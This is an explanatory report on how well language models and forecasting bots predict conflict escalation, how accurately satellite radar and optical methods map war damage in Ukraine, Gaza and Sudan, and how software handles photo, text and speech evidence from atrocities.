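Some wars are written about far more than others. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) divided the number of English-language news articles about conflict in each of 22 countries by the number of events ACLED recorded there between January 2020 and February 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but only 4.2 per event because it also had the most events. That is still about 15 times Myanmar's rate. The measure leaves out most reporting in Burmese or Hausa, which is appropriate here because language models also learn largely from English.

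Nemkova then asked two models, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, whether conflict deaths in a country over the next 30 days would be more than 30% above their recent level. Nemkova gave them only the country's name and the dates. The test covered the latest 30 months for each country, or 660 cases, of which 132 were escalations. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression on earlier months. Its inputs were 11 features of the preceding 30 days, such as total deaths and whether killing had sped up in the last two weeks, and did not include the country.

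The paper scores forecasts by F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It is high only when both are high. Unlike the AUC, it has no fixed value for chance. Predicting escalation every time gives a precision of 20%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.333. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that Nemkova reports:

| Forecaster | Cases flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
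|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 | 78 | 30% | 59% | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 456 | 110 | 24% | 83% | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | about 275 | 68 | 25% | 52% | 0.333 |
| Escalation every time | 660 | 132 | 20% | 100% | 0.333 |

The regression did best, even though seven in ten of its alarms were false. GPT-4o scored no better than a rule that always predicts escalation.

### The same answer every month

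In the seven least covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases and was right in 53. In the four most covered, Israel, Iran, Belarus and Poland, GPT-4o never predicted escalation and missed all five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. Nemkova concludes that the models were sorting countries into types rather than forecasting.

That seems right, but the amount of coverage doesn't explain it well. In the results by country, Llama also flagged every month in Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, which are among the most reported conflicts in the world, while GPT-4o flagged every month in Sudan, Haiti and Mali as well as in Myanmar. A country's reputation for violence fits these answers better than the number of articles about it. The lack of variation from month to month is also unsurprising. Most of the test months came after the models' training cutoffs, and nothing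 in the prompt distinguished a calm month from a bad one, whereas the regression used the previous month's deaths.

Nemkova next added ACLED's event counts for three earlier months to the prompts. Overall F1 fell from 0.374 to 0.252 for Llama and from 0.333 to 0.168 for GPT-4o. With the counts, the models no longer gave one answer for a whole country, but they could not tell how many events were normal for that country. Nemkova's example is that 200 events in three months mean something different in Myanmar, where fighting is constant, than in South Sudan, where it comes in bursts.

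F1 exaggerates Llama's decline. With the event data, its alarms in the least covered countries fell from 210 to 70, and the share that were correct rose from 25% to 30%. Its score dropped because it caught 21 of the 53 escalations instead of all of them. GPT-4o did get worse there, with only 8 of its 43 alarms correct, a lower share than random picks would have achieved. The event data helped only in the four most covered countries, where GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations instead of none.

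The comparison with the regression was also uneven. The language models received counts of events, although the question was about deaths, and those counts ended before the month the regression used. Nemkova acknowledges that presenting the evidence differently might have worked better.

A follow-up published in August 2026, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave the same two language models much more information: ACLED statistics, economic indicators and the scores of two machine learning models for Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The task was to predict whether deaths would rise by more than 30% over the next 14 days, which happened in 65 of 310 cases.

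Llama's F1 for predicting escalation was 0.278 when it answered once and 0.296 when it was told to reflect on its answer. The best method, which scored 0.379, prompted Llama to name the source of its uncertainty, such as conflicting reports, and then gave it a matching instruction, such as to compare the reports one by one. Predicting escalation every time would have scored 0.347, which is within the best method's margin of error (0.322 to 0.436). On 12 other countries, the method scored 0.280 and a single answer scored 0.260, but the difference was not significant.

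Both models date from 2024, so these studies are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Forecasting contests

Newer models do far better on general questions. The forecasting site Metaculus runs contests in which bots built on language models and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. A typical bot searches for news, puts a summary in the prompt and asks the model for a probability. It repeats this several times and combines the answers.

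Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and zero means a tie. The bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports −0.26 for the summer, which is statistically a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

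The other main contest, ForecastBench, includes questions about conflict. Its organisers write some questions from a template using databases, including ACLED's, and take others from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that in May AI systems had matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the database questions. One system had since ranked above them on the market questions, by a margin that could be due to chance. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the parity claim and says language models have not equalled the company's superforecasters in client work. It acknowledges that its sample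 is small, and Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

Neither contest shows how well bots forecast war. The institute's July announcement gives no separate score for the ACLED questions. Metaculus's spring analysis divides results by question format, not topic, and its examples are about Tesla deliveries and petrol prices. Even if it included a conflict score, the margin of error would probably be too large for the score to mean much. The margin on all 99 shared questions was about 3.6 points. If ten had been about war, the margin on those ten would have been over 11 points, as large as the professionals' lead in the third quarter of 2024.

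Another limitation of the market questions is that entrants can see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by August, 442 had scored worse on market questions than the price they were given, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Much of a bot's apparent skill on these questions may therefore come from copying the price. A bot asked about an offensive in the Central African Republic is unlikely to have a busy market to copy.

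### When the model has read the outcome

Contest questions are about future events, but when a language model is tested on past events, its training text may already include the outcome. This form of data leakage is called temporal leakage. For example, training text that runs to the end of 2023 includes many articles about the war in Gaza, so a model trained on it may forecast October 2023 well because it memorized what happened.

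Researchers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can find leakage where there is none. They scored five leading models only on questions settled after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have read the answers in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which the check would treat as leakage. The models' legitimate background knowledge had probably gone out of date.

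Zhang and Stadie propose two better measures of leakage. The first looks for a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff date, since background knowledge ages gradually but memory of outcomes stops abruptly. The second takes the change in a model's accuracy across the cutoff and subtracts the change in a similar model that cannot have been trained on the outcomes. To test these measures, they trained two copies of one model on the same text, except that only one copy's documents gave the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions. The first measure found a clear drop in the copy trained on the outcomes and no significant drop in the other. However, it overstated the effect, since the drop was about twice the average gain per question from training on the outcomes. Among current models, the first measure found signs of leakage in GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff but none in GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.1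 or Kimi-K2.6, although it could have missed small effects.

Even a partial memory of the outcome gives a model a big advantage. Suppose a forecaster with no leaked information would have put the risk of a war at 10%, and the war broke out. The Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, would be 0.9² = 0.81, where lower is better. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 55%, the score falls by three-quarters, to about 0.20. In general, leakage that moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth reduces the score by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*).

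Leakage therefore inflates scores most for events that were surprising and heavily reported, such as the invasion of Ukraine. Tests on past events are least trustworthy for these cases, which are the ones people most want a forecaster to get right. Training data contains less about an outbreak that few newspapers covered, so a model with equal skill everywhere would score better on famous wars than on neglected ones.

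### The war in Iran

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied a war that began after their models' training cutoffs, so the models could not recall its outcomes from training. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026 and wrote 42 questions about what would happen next. For each moment, they gave models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of news from 12 outlets.

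On 27 February, the day before the attack, most of the models treated open war as close. Claude argued that the American build-up had become too large for Washington to reverse without losing credibility. When asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave much more weight to reports of progress at talks in Geneva, while Claude kept its view. So some of the forecasts depended on which question the researchers asked. Li and colleagues judge the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many governments and armed groups.

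The study provides little evidence on whether models can tell a coming war from a crisis that will pass, because every moment it tested came from a crisis that became a war. A model that always predicted escalation would have appeared to forecast well. One question for 27 February even mentioned the announcement of Operation Epic Fury, the American offensive.

The news articles given to the models may also have contained later information. The paper dates one of Claude's answers to 28 February, but the answer discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Iran's supreme leader, which the paper's timeline dates to 3 March. Either the paper misdated the answer or some of the articles had been updated. Li and colleagues do not present the study as a benchmark, and it is mainly useful as a record of how current models reason about an ongoing war.

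### From famous wars to neglected ones

Skill on well-covered questions may not carry over to neglected wars, because contest bots depend on the information they can find. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey said research quality was a bottleneck. Li and colleagues collected 1,787 articles on Iran in five weeks. A bot would find far less in English about Myanmar, and less still about fighting in one of its provinces.

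Some forecasting skill may carry over to neglected countries, since Nemkova's regression worked about as well there as in famous ones. It needed only event data, which exist for both. A current model that could download ACLED's figures and run its own regression might do as well, then improve on it by reading the news. None of these studies tried that. Skill at forecasting from event data would probably transfer better than skill at forecasting from news.

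A test could pair wars that escalate about equally often but receive different amounts of coverage. In Nemkova's data, Myanmar and Ukraine each escalated in 3 of 30 months, and the Central African Republic and Mali each in 9. The rates need to be similar because F1 rises with how often escalation occurs, so comparing raw scores between countries can mislead. Each month, before the outcome is known, current models would forecast both wars in each pair using news alone, event data alone, and both together. Nemkova's regression and analysts who know the countries would forecast the same months. If a model beat the regression in Ukraine but not in Myanmar, its skill would not have carried over. Adding Burmese-language news would then test whether the problem was the model or its sources.

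Following ten pairs for a year would give 120 monthly forecasts in each group. If a fifth of those months brought an escalation, each group would have about 24 escalations, as few as the proposed test on new wars would collect in ten years. The margin of error on the difference in recall between the groups would be about 28 percentage points, so one year could reveal only a large gap. Shorter forecast periods would supply more cases, but ACLED's records are also thinner where few reporters work, so the organisers would need local monitors to check outcomes in the neglected wars.

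## How accurately satellites and algorithms map destruction

Researchers can check a damage map sooner than a forecast because the damage has already happened. Their accuracy figures still differ, even for a single method. For the pixel-wise t-test, they have published AUCs of 0.88, 0.76 and 0.66, all for towns in Ukraine. Much of the difference probably comes from which buildings each team included in its evaluation, how it averaged them, and which ones it treated as undamaged.

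### What the satellites record

Optical satellites photograph reflected sunlight, so they need daylight and a clear sky. In the best commercial images, each pixel covers 30 to 50 cm of ground, enough to show a hole in a roof or rubble in a street. Because the satellites look almost straight down, the images show roofs much better than walls. The images are also expensive. Ballinger (2024), in *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, puts the price of photographing all of Ukraine once at $13.9 million.

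Sentinel-1, the European radar satellite whose images are free, sends out microwaves with a wavelength of 5.6 cm. It records the strength, or amplitude, of the echo and its phase, the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives.

The amplitude of a radar echo depends on the shape and material of whatever the microwaves hit. A standing house often returns a strong echo, because its wall and the ground form a corner that bounces the microwaves back to the satellite. If the house collapses, the rubble scatters them and the echo weakens. Destroying a flat-roofed warehouse can strengthen the echo, because the intact roof reflects the microwaves away from the satellite and the rubble sends more of them back. Software therefore has to look for both stronger and weaker echoes. Phase is much more sensitive to small shifts, because a centimetre or two is a large part of a 5.6 cm wavelength.

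### Matching echoes in Gaza

Coherence measures how well the phases in two radar images agree. Within a small window of neighbouring measurements, the software calculates how much the phase of each one changed between the two passes. Coherence is close to 1 if the change is the same across the window, which means the ground has kept its structure, and close to 0 if the changes look random. Collapsed buildings lower coherence, but so do growing crops, wet soil and building work.

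Scher and Van Den Hoek used 321 Sentinel-1 images to follow Gaza from October 2023 to October 2024. For each of 61 wartime images, the method has four steps:

1. The software pairs the wartime image with about two dozen pre-war images, calculates the coherence of each pair, and averages the results for every 40-metre square of ground.
2. It does the same with a pre-war image taken at about the same time of year, choosing pairs with similar gaps in time. This gives each square its normal coherence and the standard deviation, a measure of how much that coherence usually varies.
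3. It marks a square as damaged if the coherence has fallen by more than a fixed amount and is also more than two standard deviations below normal.
4. It counts a building as damaged if marked squares cover at least 99% of its outline.

A city block might have a normal coherence of 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so any value below 0.60 meets the two-standard-deviation threshold for damage. A farmhouse among orchards might have a normal coherence of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.15. Its coherence would have to fall below −0.05, but coherence cannot be negative, so the method could never detect the farmhouse's destruction. About 14% of Gaza's buildings stood in areas where coherence varied too much to monitor.

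The method detected 86.2% of the damage that UNOSAT's analysts had marked in the areas suitable for monitoring, and 74.8% across all of Gaza. The study's abstract puts the detection rate at 92.5%, but that figure is the overall agreement, which averages the method's success at finding damage with its success at correctly identifying undamaged places. The share detected rose from 45% in UNOSAT's survey of 15 October 2023 to 79% in the survey of 6 September 2024, probably because each new satellite pass gave the software another chance to detect the same ruin. The maps were thus least complete in the first week, when aid agencies had little other information.

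The false positive rate of 1.2% comes from running the method on a quiet period before the war, at the places UNOSAT later marked. It includes errors caused by weather and construction, such as new roofs and solar panels, but not intact houses that the software marks because the block beside them collapsed, since nothing was collapsing then. With squares 40 metres wide, that mistake is probably common in wartime, so 1.2% is likely too low.

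By the end of the first year the method had marked 191,263 buildings, or 58% of all buildings in Gaza. Combining its detections with UNOSAT's gives more than 214,000, 31% above UNOSAT's figure alone. The combined total includes damage that only one of them found, but also false alarms from both.

### The pixel-wise t-test

Ballinger's method ignores phase and uses only the strength of the echo. This keeps the original 10-metre pixels, and the calculation is simple enough to do by hand. For each pixel, the software compares about 30 images from the year before the war with about five from a two-month period after the damage. Ślesiński, Karwowska and Lewińska (2026), in *Fusion of AlphaEarth Embeddings and Sentinel-1 Time-Series*, write the test as

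t = |m₂ − m₁| / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is the average strength of the echo, s its standard deviation and n the number of images, with 1 for the earlier period and 2 for the later one. A large t means that the echo changed by much more than it normally varies.

If the echo from a house falls by half, or 3 decibels, and its standard deviation is 1 decibel in both periods, t is 3 divided by √(1/30 + 1/5), or about 6.2. If the echo from a railway station falls by the same amount, but trains and crowds raise its standard deviation to 4 decibels, t is only about 1.6. Ballinger's best cutoff for Ukraine was 1.63, so the software would mark the house and narrowly miss the station.

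The satellite views most places from two directions and records the echo in two polarisations (orientations of the wave), so most pixels have four values of t. The software keeps the largest value for each pixel, averages these within each building's outline and compares the result with the cutoff.

Ballinger suggests that users can set the cutoff by statistical significance, for example at the 99% level. But keeping the largest of four values makes false alarms more common than that level implies. If the four values were independent and each had a 1% chance of exceeding the cutoff in an unchanged pixel, the method would mark about 4% of unchanged pixels as damaged. In Kharkiv, where UNOSAT had marked under 1% of buildings as damaged, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the real damage.

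To test the method, Ballinger matched UNOSAT's points to the outlines of 633,199 buildings in 12 places. These are the results for six of them:

| Place | Share damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | 0.9% | 0.82 | 25% | 32% |
| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 0.88 | 46% | 55% |
| Aleppo | 31% | 0.70 | 48% | 80% |
| Mariupol | 31% | 0.72 | 59% | 86% |
| Gaza Strip | 34% | 0.81 | 53% | 82% |
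| Raqqa | 45% | 0.77 | 64% | 91% |

The often quoted AUC of 0.88 is for eight Ukrainian cities pooled together. The AUCs for the individual cities range from 0.72 to 0.88. For the whole Gaza Strip, the AUC is 0.81, using damage that UNOSAT had recorded by early January 2024. The AUC for all 12 places together is 0.78.

A pooled score can be higher than the scores for most individual places because it rises when the method rates buildings in Kharkiv, nearly all of them intact, as less likely to be damaged than buildings in Mariupol. That doesn't help someone find the ruined houses within Mariupol. The precision and recall figures are also too favorable, because Ballinger chose the cutoff for each place using that place's own labels, which an agency would not have in a new war.

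Most of the false alarms are close to real damage. Half are within 31 metres of a building that UNOSAT marked as damaged, and some may be real damage that UNOSAT's analysts could not see from above. The method is therefore better at finding damaged neighbourhoods than individual damaged houses. Its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.79 when the task was to detect whether a 500-metre square contained any damaged building.

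### A classifier trained on UNOSAT's points

UNOSAT's analysts examine detailed optical images, put a point on each building they consider damaged, and grade the damage. "Destroyed" means at least half the structure has collapsed. "Severe damage" means a collapsed roof or other visible collapse, and "moderate damage" covers a damaged roof or a lot of debris around the building. "Possible damage" covers small traces of debris, cases where the analyst is unsure, and buildings surrounded by damaged ones. When UNOSAT added the "possible" category to its Gaza surveys in April 2024, the number of marked buildings was 39% higher than in March, though continued fighting must account for part of the rise. Scher and Van Den Hoek, who counted all four categories as damage, note that the categories have no basis in structural engineering.

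Dietrich and colleagues used only the two most severe damage categories, which gave them 10,934 points in 18 areas of Ukraine. They trained their software on the four areas with the most points, including Mariupol and the north-western outskirts of Kyiv, and tested it on the other 14.

For each point, the software takes the strength of the echo over one year before the war and over a later three-month period. It reduces each series to seven statistics, such as the average, the maximum and the standard deviation. With two polarisations and two periods, that makes 28 numbers. A random forest of 50 decision trees, the same kind of model that Mueller and Rauh use for forecasting, turns them into a damage score between 0 and 1. In training, a three-month period counts as "undamaged" if it ended before the invasion and "damaged" if it ended after the date of UNOSAT's image. The researchers discarded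 the periods in between because nobody knows which day each building was hit.

The classifier's AUC was 0.81 in the 14 test areas. At a cutoff of 0.5, its recall was 85% and its precision was 67%. At the stricter setting described earlier, a cutoff of 0.655, its recall was 46.5% and its precision was 90%.

The 90% precision depends on the share of damaged cases in the test. The reported rates imply that about a third of the test cases were damaged, a far higher share than in Ukraine as a whole. The false positive rate at this cutoff was 2.7%. If 30 of 1,000 buildings were damaged, the classifier would find 14 of them and also mark 26 intact buildings as damaged, for a precision of 35%.

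The team's national total of over 400,000 damaged buildings is also 2.7% of the 15 million buildings covered, so false alarms alone could produce it if the test's false positive rate held across the country. The rate is probably lower in the finished map, which averages the scores over each building's outline and drops buildings that the software had already marked before the invasion. Much of the damage is clearly real, since the map marks 43% of buildings as damaged in the Bakhmut district, where the two armies fought for months. But in regions far from the front, the map shows considerably more damage than World Bank estimates do, according to a comparison in the study's supplement. Dietrich and colleagues attribute most of that excess to construction and other peacetime changes, which their model cannot distinguish from destruction.

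### What counts as undamaged

To calculate a false positive rate or an AUC, researchers need a set of undamaged buildings, and they choose it in different ways. Ballinger counts every building without a UNOSAT point as undamaged. This includes buildings hit after UNOSAT's image was taken and buildings whose damage its analysts missed, so correctly detecting that damage counts as a false positive. The set also includes thousands of houses on streets that were never shelled, which are easy to classify correctly and raise the score.

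Dietrich and colleagues take their undamaged examples from the places that UNOSAT marked as damaged, using images from 2021, before the invasion. Those buildings were almost certainly intact then, except perhaps in the east, where fighting had begun in 2014. When the team reran the t-test with this definition and their own time periods, the AUC was 0.76. Leaving out Chernihiv and Kharkiv, which supplied 61% of the test points, probably would not have raised it, because Ballinger had already used both cities to set the cutoff. The test areas also changed, so the definition alone may not explain the drop from 0.88.

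The stricter definition also has a gap, because its undamaged cases all date from peacetime. The software is therefore never tested on an intact house next to a ruined one, and Ballinger's results suggest that most false alarms occur at such houses. A relief agency sending engineers to particular addresses would probably see lower precision than either study reports.

The published peer review shows that these comparisons are unsettled. One reviewer recommended rejecting the paper and asked why it did not agree better with UNOSAT and why its totals were so far from the World Bank's. Dietrich and colleagues replied that they had misread the World Bank's figures, which count housing units, so one block of flats can add dozens to the total. They also listed earlier radar studies of Ukraine with scores between 58% and 69%, but left the list out of the paper because the studies used such different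 labels and tests. The reviewer later recommended publication.

### The same detector in two cities

Even if a detector's error rates were known exactly, its precision would change from city to city. Take a detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and two cities of 100,000 buildings each:

| | 5% of buildings damaged | 50% of buildings damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 5,000 | 50,000 |
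| Correct detections | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| False alarms | 4,750 | 2,500 |
| Total marked | 8,750 | 42,500 |
| Precision | 46% | 94% |

In the lightly damaged city, more than half of the buildings marked as damaged are intact, and a journalist who relied on the map would overstate the number of damaged buildings by 75%. In the heavily damaged city, nearly every marked building is damaged, but the journalist would understate the total by 15%.

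A user who knows a detector's recall and false positive rate can correct its totals by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of buildings marked, then dividing by the recall minus the false positive rate. This gives (8.75% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 5% for the first city and (42.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 50% for the second, both of which match the true shares. However, the correction does not identify which buildings are false alarms, and it works only if the error rates measured in one place hold in another. If the false positive rate in the first city were actually 7%, the detector would mark 10,650 buildings, and a correction that still assumed 5% would give a total of about 7,500 instead of 5,000.

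### From one city or war to the next

Deep networks (neural networks with many layers) assess damage in detailed optical images much as UNOSAT's analysts do. The network compares images of the same streets from before and after the fighting, outlines the buildings and gives each a damage grade. Developers train most of these networks on xBD, a public collection of labelled images from 19 natural disasters, because no comparable public set exists for war.

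Risso, Goffi and colleagues (2025), in *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones*, tested four networks from the winning entry in an xBD contest on 6,310 buildings in Mariupol. When the networks were retrained on three quarters of the studied area and tested on the rest, the best F1 was 69% for separating damaged buildings from undamaged ones and 59% for three grades of damage. With training on natural disasters alone, the best scores were 65% and 47%. Before retraining, the networks could detect that a building had changed but were poor at recognising moderate war damage. The 69% combines an F1 of 86% for damaged buildings with 57% for undamaged ones, so the network is less reliable at identifying homes that families could return to.

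In *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, Gapp, Henry and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer network and 5,075 buildings in six Ukrainian cities. The network's score, which combines finding the buildings with grading their damage on a four-point scale, was 0.79 on disaster images held back from training and between 0.30 and 0.48 in the Ukrainian cities. When the team retrained the network on five of the cities and tested it on the sixth, it scored between 0.41 and 0.67, depending on which city was left out. The lowest score was for Hostomel and Irpin, where a cluster of small industrial buildings with metal roofs looked unlike anything in the training images.

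Labelling 12 buildings in Mariupol for each damage grade, about half an hour's work, raised the grading score there from 0.13 to 0.49. An agency could do the same at the start of a new war if it could buy the images.

Ballinger describes an earlier neural network for Syria, built by a team under the economist Hannes Mueller, whose conflict forecasts appear in earlier sections. Its AUC for Raqqa was 0.87 when the training data included the city and 0.58 when the team trained it only on Aleppo. The t-test, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.77 for Raqqa.

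Simpler methods seem to lose less accuracy when applied to new places or events. Ślesiński and colleagues tested the t-test on 75,825 buildings in seven Ukrainian cities, alone and combined with Google's AlphaEarth data, which summarise a year of satellite measurements for each 10-metre square as 64 numbers. A small trained model that combined the two averaged an AUC of 0.686 when its training data included the city being tested, but 0.614 when they did not. The t-test alone scored 0.657, and a fixed weighted average of the two sources, which needed no training, scored 0.676. Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues (2025), in *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response*, found the same pattern for natural disasters. Their most elaborate network scored highest on disasters it had seen in training (0.80) but fell to 0.66 on new ones, while a plain network fell only from 0.76 to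 0.71.

The 0.657 is well below Ballinger's figures, which average 0.80 for the five cities that both studies cover. Both studies used Ballinger's labels, but Ślesiński and colleagues used images from a single orbit, and Ballinger gave large buildings more weight than small ones, which probably raised Ballinger's scores. The difference between two teams running nearly the same test is as large as most of the gains reported for new methods.

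There is less evidence on how well these methods transfer from one war to another. Ballinger's method did somewhat worse in Syria and Iraq than in most of Ukraine, which Ballinger attributes to fighting during the "before" period. Scher and Van Den Hoek's coherence method found 75% of UNOSAT's points in Gaza and about 60% in Ukraine, according to a preliminary figure they gave Dietrich's team. Dietrich and colleagues have tested their classifier only in Ukraine. In their first draft, they predicted that it would transfer well to other places, which the sceptical reviewer called "unfounded". The team answered that the current model was meant only for Ukraine and would need some retraining elsewhere, but the published paper still lists transferability among the method's advantages.

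### What the maps miss

Damage to walls is the most obvious gap in optical maps. A shell can tear open the side of a block of flats and leave the roof whole, so the image shows no damage. Scher and Van Den Hoek cite a check against an earthquake in which reading optical images missed 27% of the damage. Radar images the ground from the side and can pick up some façade damage, which may be one reason it marked more buildings as damaged in Gaza than UNOSAT did. Without inspections on the ground, nobody can say how many of those additional buildings were actually damaged.

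Scher and Van Den Hoek's map does not record a second strike on a building already marked as damaged, so a house that lost part of its roof in October and collapsed in March stays in the same category. UNOSAT's repeated surveys of Gaza grade the severity of damage, so they can reclassify such a house from "moderate damage" to "destroyed".

Small buildings are a bigger problem for radar. In Ballinger's data, 26% of buildings are smaller than one 10-metre pixel and 62% are smaller than two. Dietrich and colleagues left out every building under 50 square metres, which removed more than 11 million of the 26.5 million on their map of Ukraine. In the natural-disaster study, the software detected none of the damage from an earthquake in Mexico, where a few scattered small buildings had collapsed in a dense city.

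These weaknesses combine in the countryside. Crops and trees make the radar signal vary so much that destroyed buildings are hard to detect. The classifier for Ukraine misclassifies farmland as damage, so its developers hide everything outside known building outlines, and any village missing from the outline map is also missing from the damage map. In Darfur, many village houses are thatched huts a few metres across, and an attacker can burn a hundred of them without causing a change that shows up reliably in 10-metre pixels. None of the accuracy figures in this section comes from Africa.

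Even a perfect damage map would leave out most of what an investigator needs to know. In Gaza, airstrikes, ground fighting, controlled demolitions and nearby explosions all damaged buildings, and a fall in coherence looks much the same in each case, so it does not identify the weapon or who fired it. Whether an attack was lawful depends on things such as what was inside the building, what the attacker knew and how many civilians the attacker expected to harm. The maps also do not show whether anybody was at home, and Dietrich and colleagues point out that an attack on an inhabited block means something different from one on a block whose residents have already fled.

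### Reading images of Sudan by eye

Human analysts have done the most influential satellite work on the war in Sudan. A team at Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab has tracked the burning of villages in Darfur by checking heat readings from NASA satellites against detailed commercial images taken before and after. The heat sensors are coarse and also pick up farmers burning their fields, so the analysts use them to decide where to look, then search the images for roofless huts and scorched ground.

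On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher in North Darfur after a siege of about 18 months. Within two days the Yale analysts reported clusters of objects the size of human bodies near the group's vehicles, and patches of reddish ground beside some of them. They compared the images with earlier ones of the same streets and with videos the fighters had posted. In December the lab reported about 150 such clusters. Nearly 60 had disappeared within a month, and eight areas of freshly disturbed earth had appeared nearby, which the analysts took as signs that the group was disposing of bodies.

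None of the damage-mapping software described above could have done this. Gunmen who shoot people in the street leave the buildings standing, so a damage map of El Fasher would have shown little change where the killing was worst. No one had trained software to look for bodies, either. The analysts noticed something that fit none of their existing categories and worked out what it might mean from where the vehicles stood, what the fighters had filmed and who controlled the district. They could not have identified the killers from the photographs alone.

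The lab's method has no published error rate, however. Nobody knows how often its analysts would mistake bundles of clothing in a street for bodies, and the lab's wording, "consistent with", allows for that possibility. Clusters do not give a death toll, because one may contain two bodies or twenty, and people killed indoors do not appear in the images. The lab could measure its false positive rate by giving analysts a mix of images from El Fasher and from similar towns at peace, without telling them which was which.

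People also grade damage slowly. Gapp and colleagues cite an estimate that one person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour, so a single pass over Gaza's 330,000 buildings would take one person at least 3,300 hours. Software can cover a country every few weeks, so it can narrow down where analysts look. Analysts and software both need genuine images. They also depend on companies and governments for access to those images, which is sometimes withheld.

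### A test of transfer

The studies so far cannot show how well a method will work in the next war, because each changed the labels, the cutoff or the definition of "undamaged" along with the place. A proper test would keep those three fixed. Each team would submit its software with the cutoff already set, and an organiser would run every program on towns from wars that no team had used for training. Besides Ukraine and Gaza, the test should include lightly damaged cities and at least one rural area in Africa, such as a group of villages in Darfur.

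In each town, the organiser would draw buildings at random, including intact ones next to ruins, and analysts who had not seen the software's results would label them from detailed images. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 250 damaged buildings. Measuring a false positive rate of about 1% to within 0.3 points takes roughly 4,200 intact ones. Neighbouring buildings tend to be in similar condition, so both samples would have to be somewhat larger, but one person labelling 100 buildings an hour would need only a week or two per town. In a lightly damaged town, the organiser would have to pick extra buildings from the damaged districts to find enough damaged ones.

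Engineers should also inspect some of the same buildings on the ground to find out how much wall damage both the analysts and the software miss, which no comparison between satellite images can reveal. This is the expensive part, and it is possible only in places that are safe to visit, such as towns that Ukraine has retaken.

The results should give recall and the false positive rate separately for small and large buildings, because users need those rates to correct a total. If a method's two rates stayed within a few points across wars, an agency could use it from the first day of a new war. Otherwise, the agency would have to label some local buildings first. The retraining results suggest that a few dozen labeled buildings might improve the grading, but checking the false positive rate would still take thousands.

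## How well software finds and checks evidence in photographs and video

The people who build tools for searching video archives publish far fewer accuracy figures than the teams that map damage. One reason may be that missed clips are hard to count, because a search returns only the clips that the software flagged and nobody watches the rest. A damage map covers every building in a town, so an engineer can still find a ruin that the software marked as intact.

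### Finding copies

Archives often receive the same clip many times, because people repost, trim and compress it. An ordinary hash can't find such copies, because any edit changes it completely. Software for removing duplicates instead uses a perceptual hash, which changes only slightly when the picture does. One common version shrinks a picture to a grid of 9 by 8 grey cells and records whether each cell is brighter than its right-hand neighbour, which gives 64 yes-or-no values. A compressed copy shares nearly all of these values with the original, and the user decides how many differences to allow.

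Software that allows too many differing answers when it looks for duplicates can remove evidence. *The Damascus Dossier*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a leak of roughly 100,000 photographs, many of them duplicates, in which Syria's former government documented torture and killings. Pictures of two victims on the same floor, taken from the same angle, might differ in only a few of the 64 answers. A program that treated them as copies and discarded one would delete a victim from the record, so it is safer to group likely copies than to discard them.

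### Reading, transcribing and translating

Many of the Damascus photographs carry a white label with a victim's number and the unit responsible. The engineers who processed the leak wrote software to find the white rectangles, but early versions missed labels that held a lot of text. A widely used text-reading program was unreliable on the Arabic. Apple's software also did badly until the engineers switched off its language correction, which favours real words when characters are unclear. This correction helps with correspondence but corrupts prisoner numbers. The engineers give no error rate, and they kept a step for investigators to correct the text by hand.

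Speech is no easier for software. A United Nations machine transcript of a Geneva press briefing spells the surname of Nicholas Koumjian, who heads the UN's investigation of crimes in Myanmar, first as "Kungjyan" and then as "Khumjian". A search for the correct spelling would find neither. Phone recordings made under fire would probably be harder to transcribe than this formal briefing.

When software misspells names in transcripts, searches are more likely to miss people who are mentioned only once, as victims tend to be. If the software spells a name correctly 70% of the time, a search for a villager mentioned once has a 30% chance of finding nothing. For a commander mentioned five times, the chance of missing every mention is about 0.2%, provided the errors are independent.

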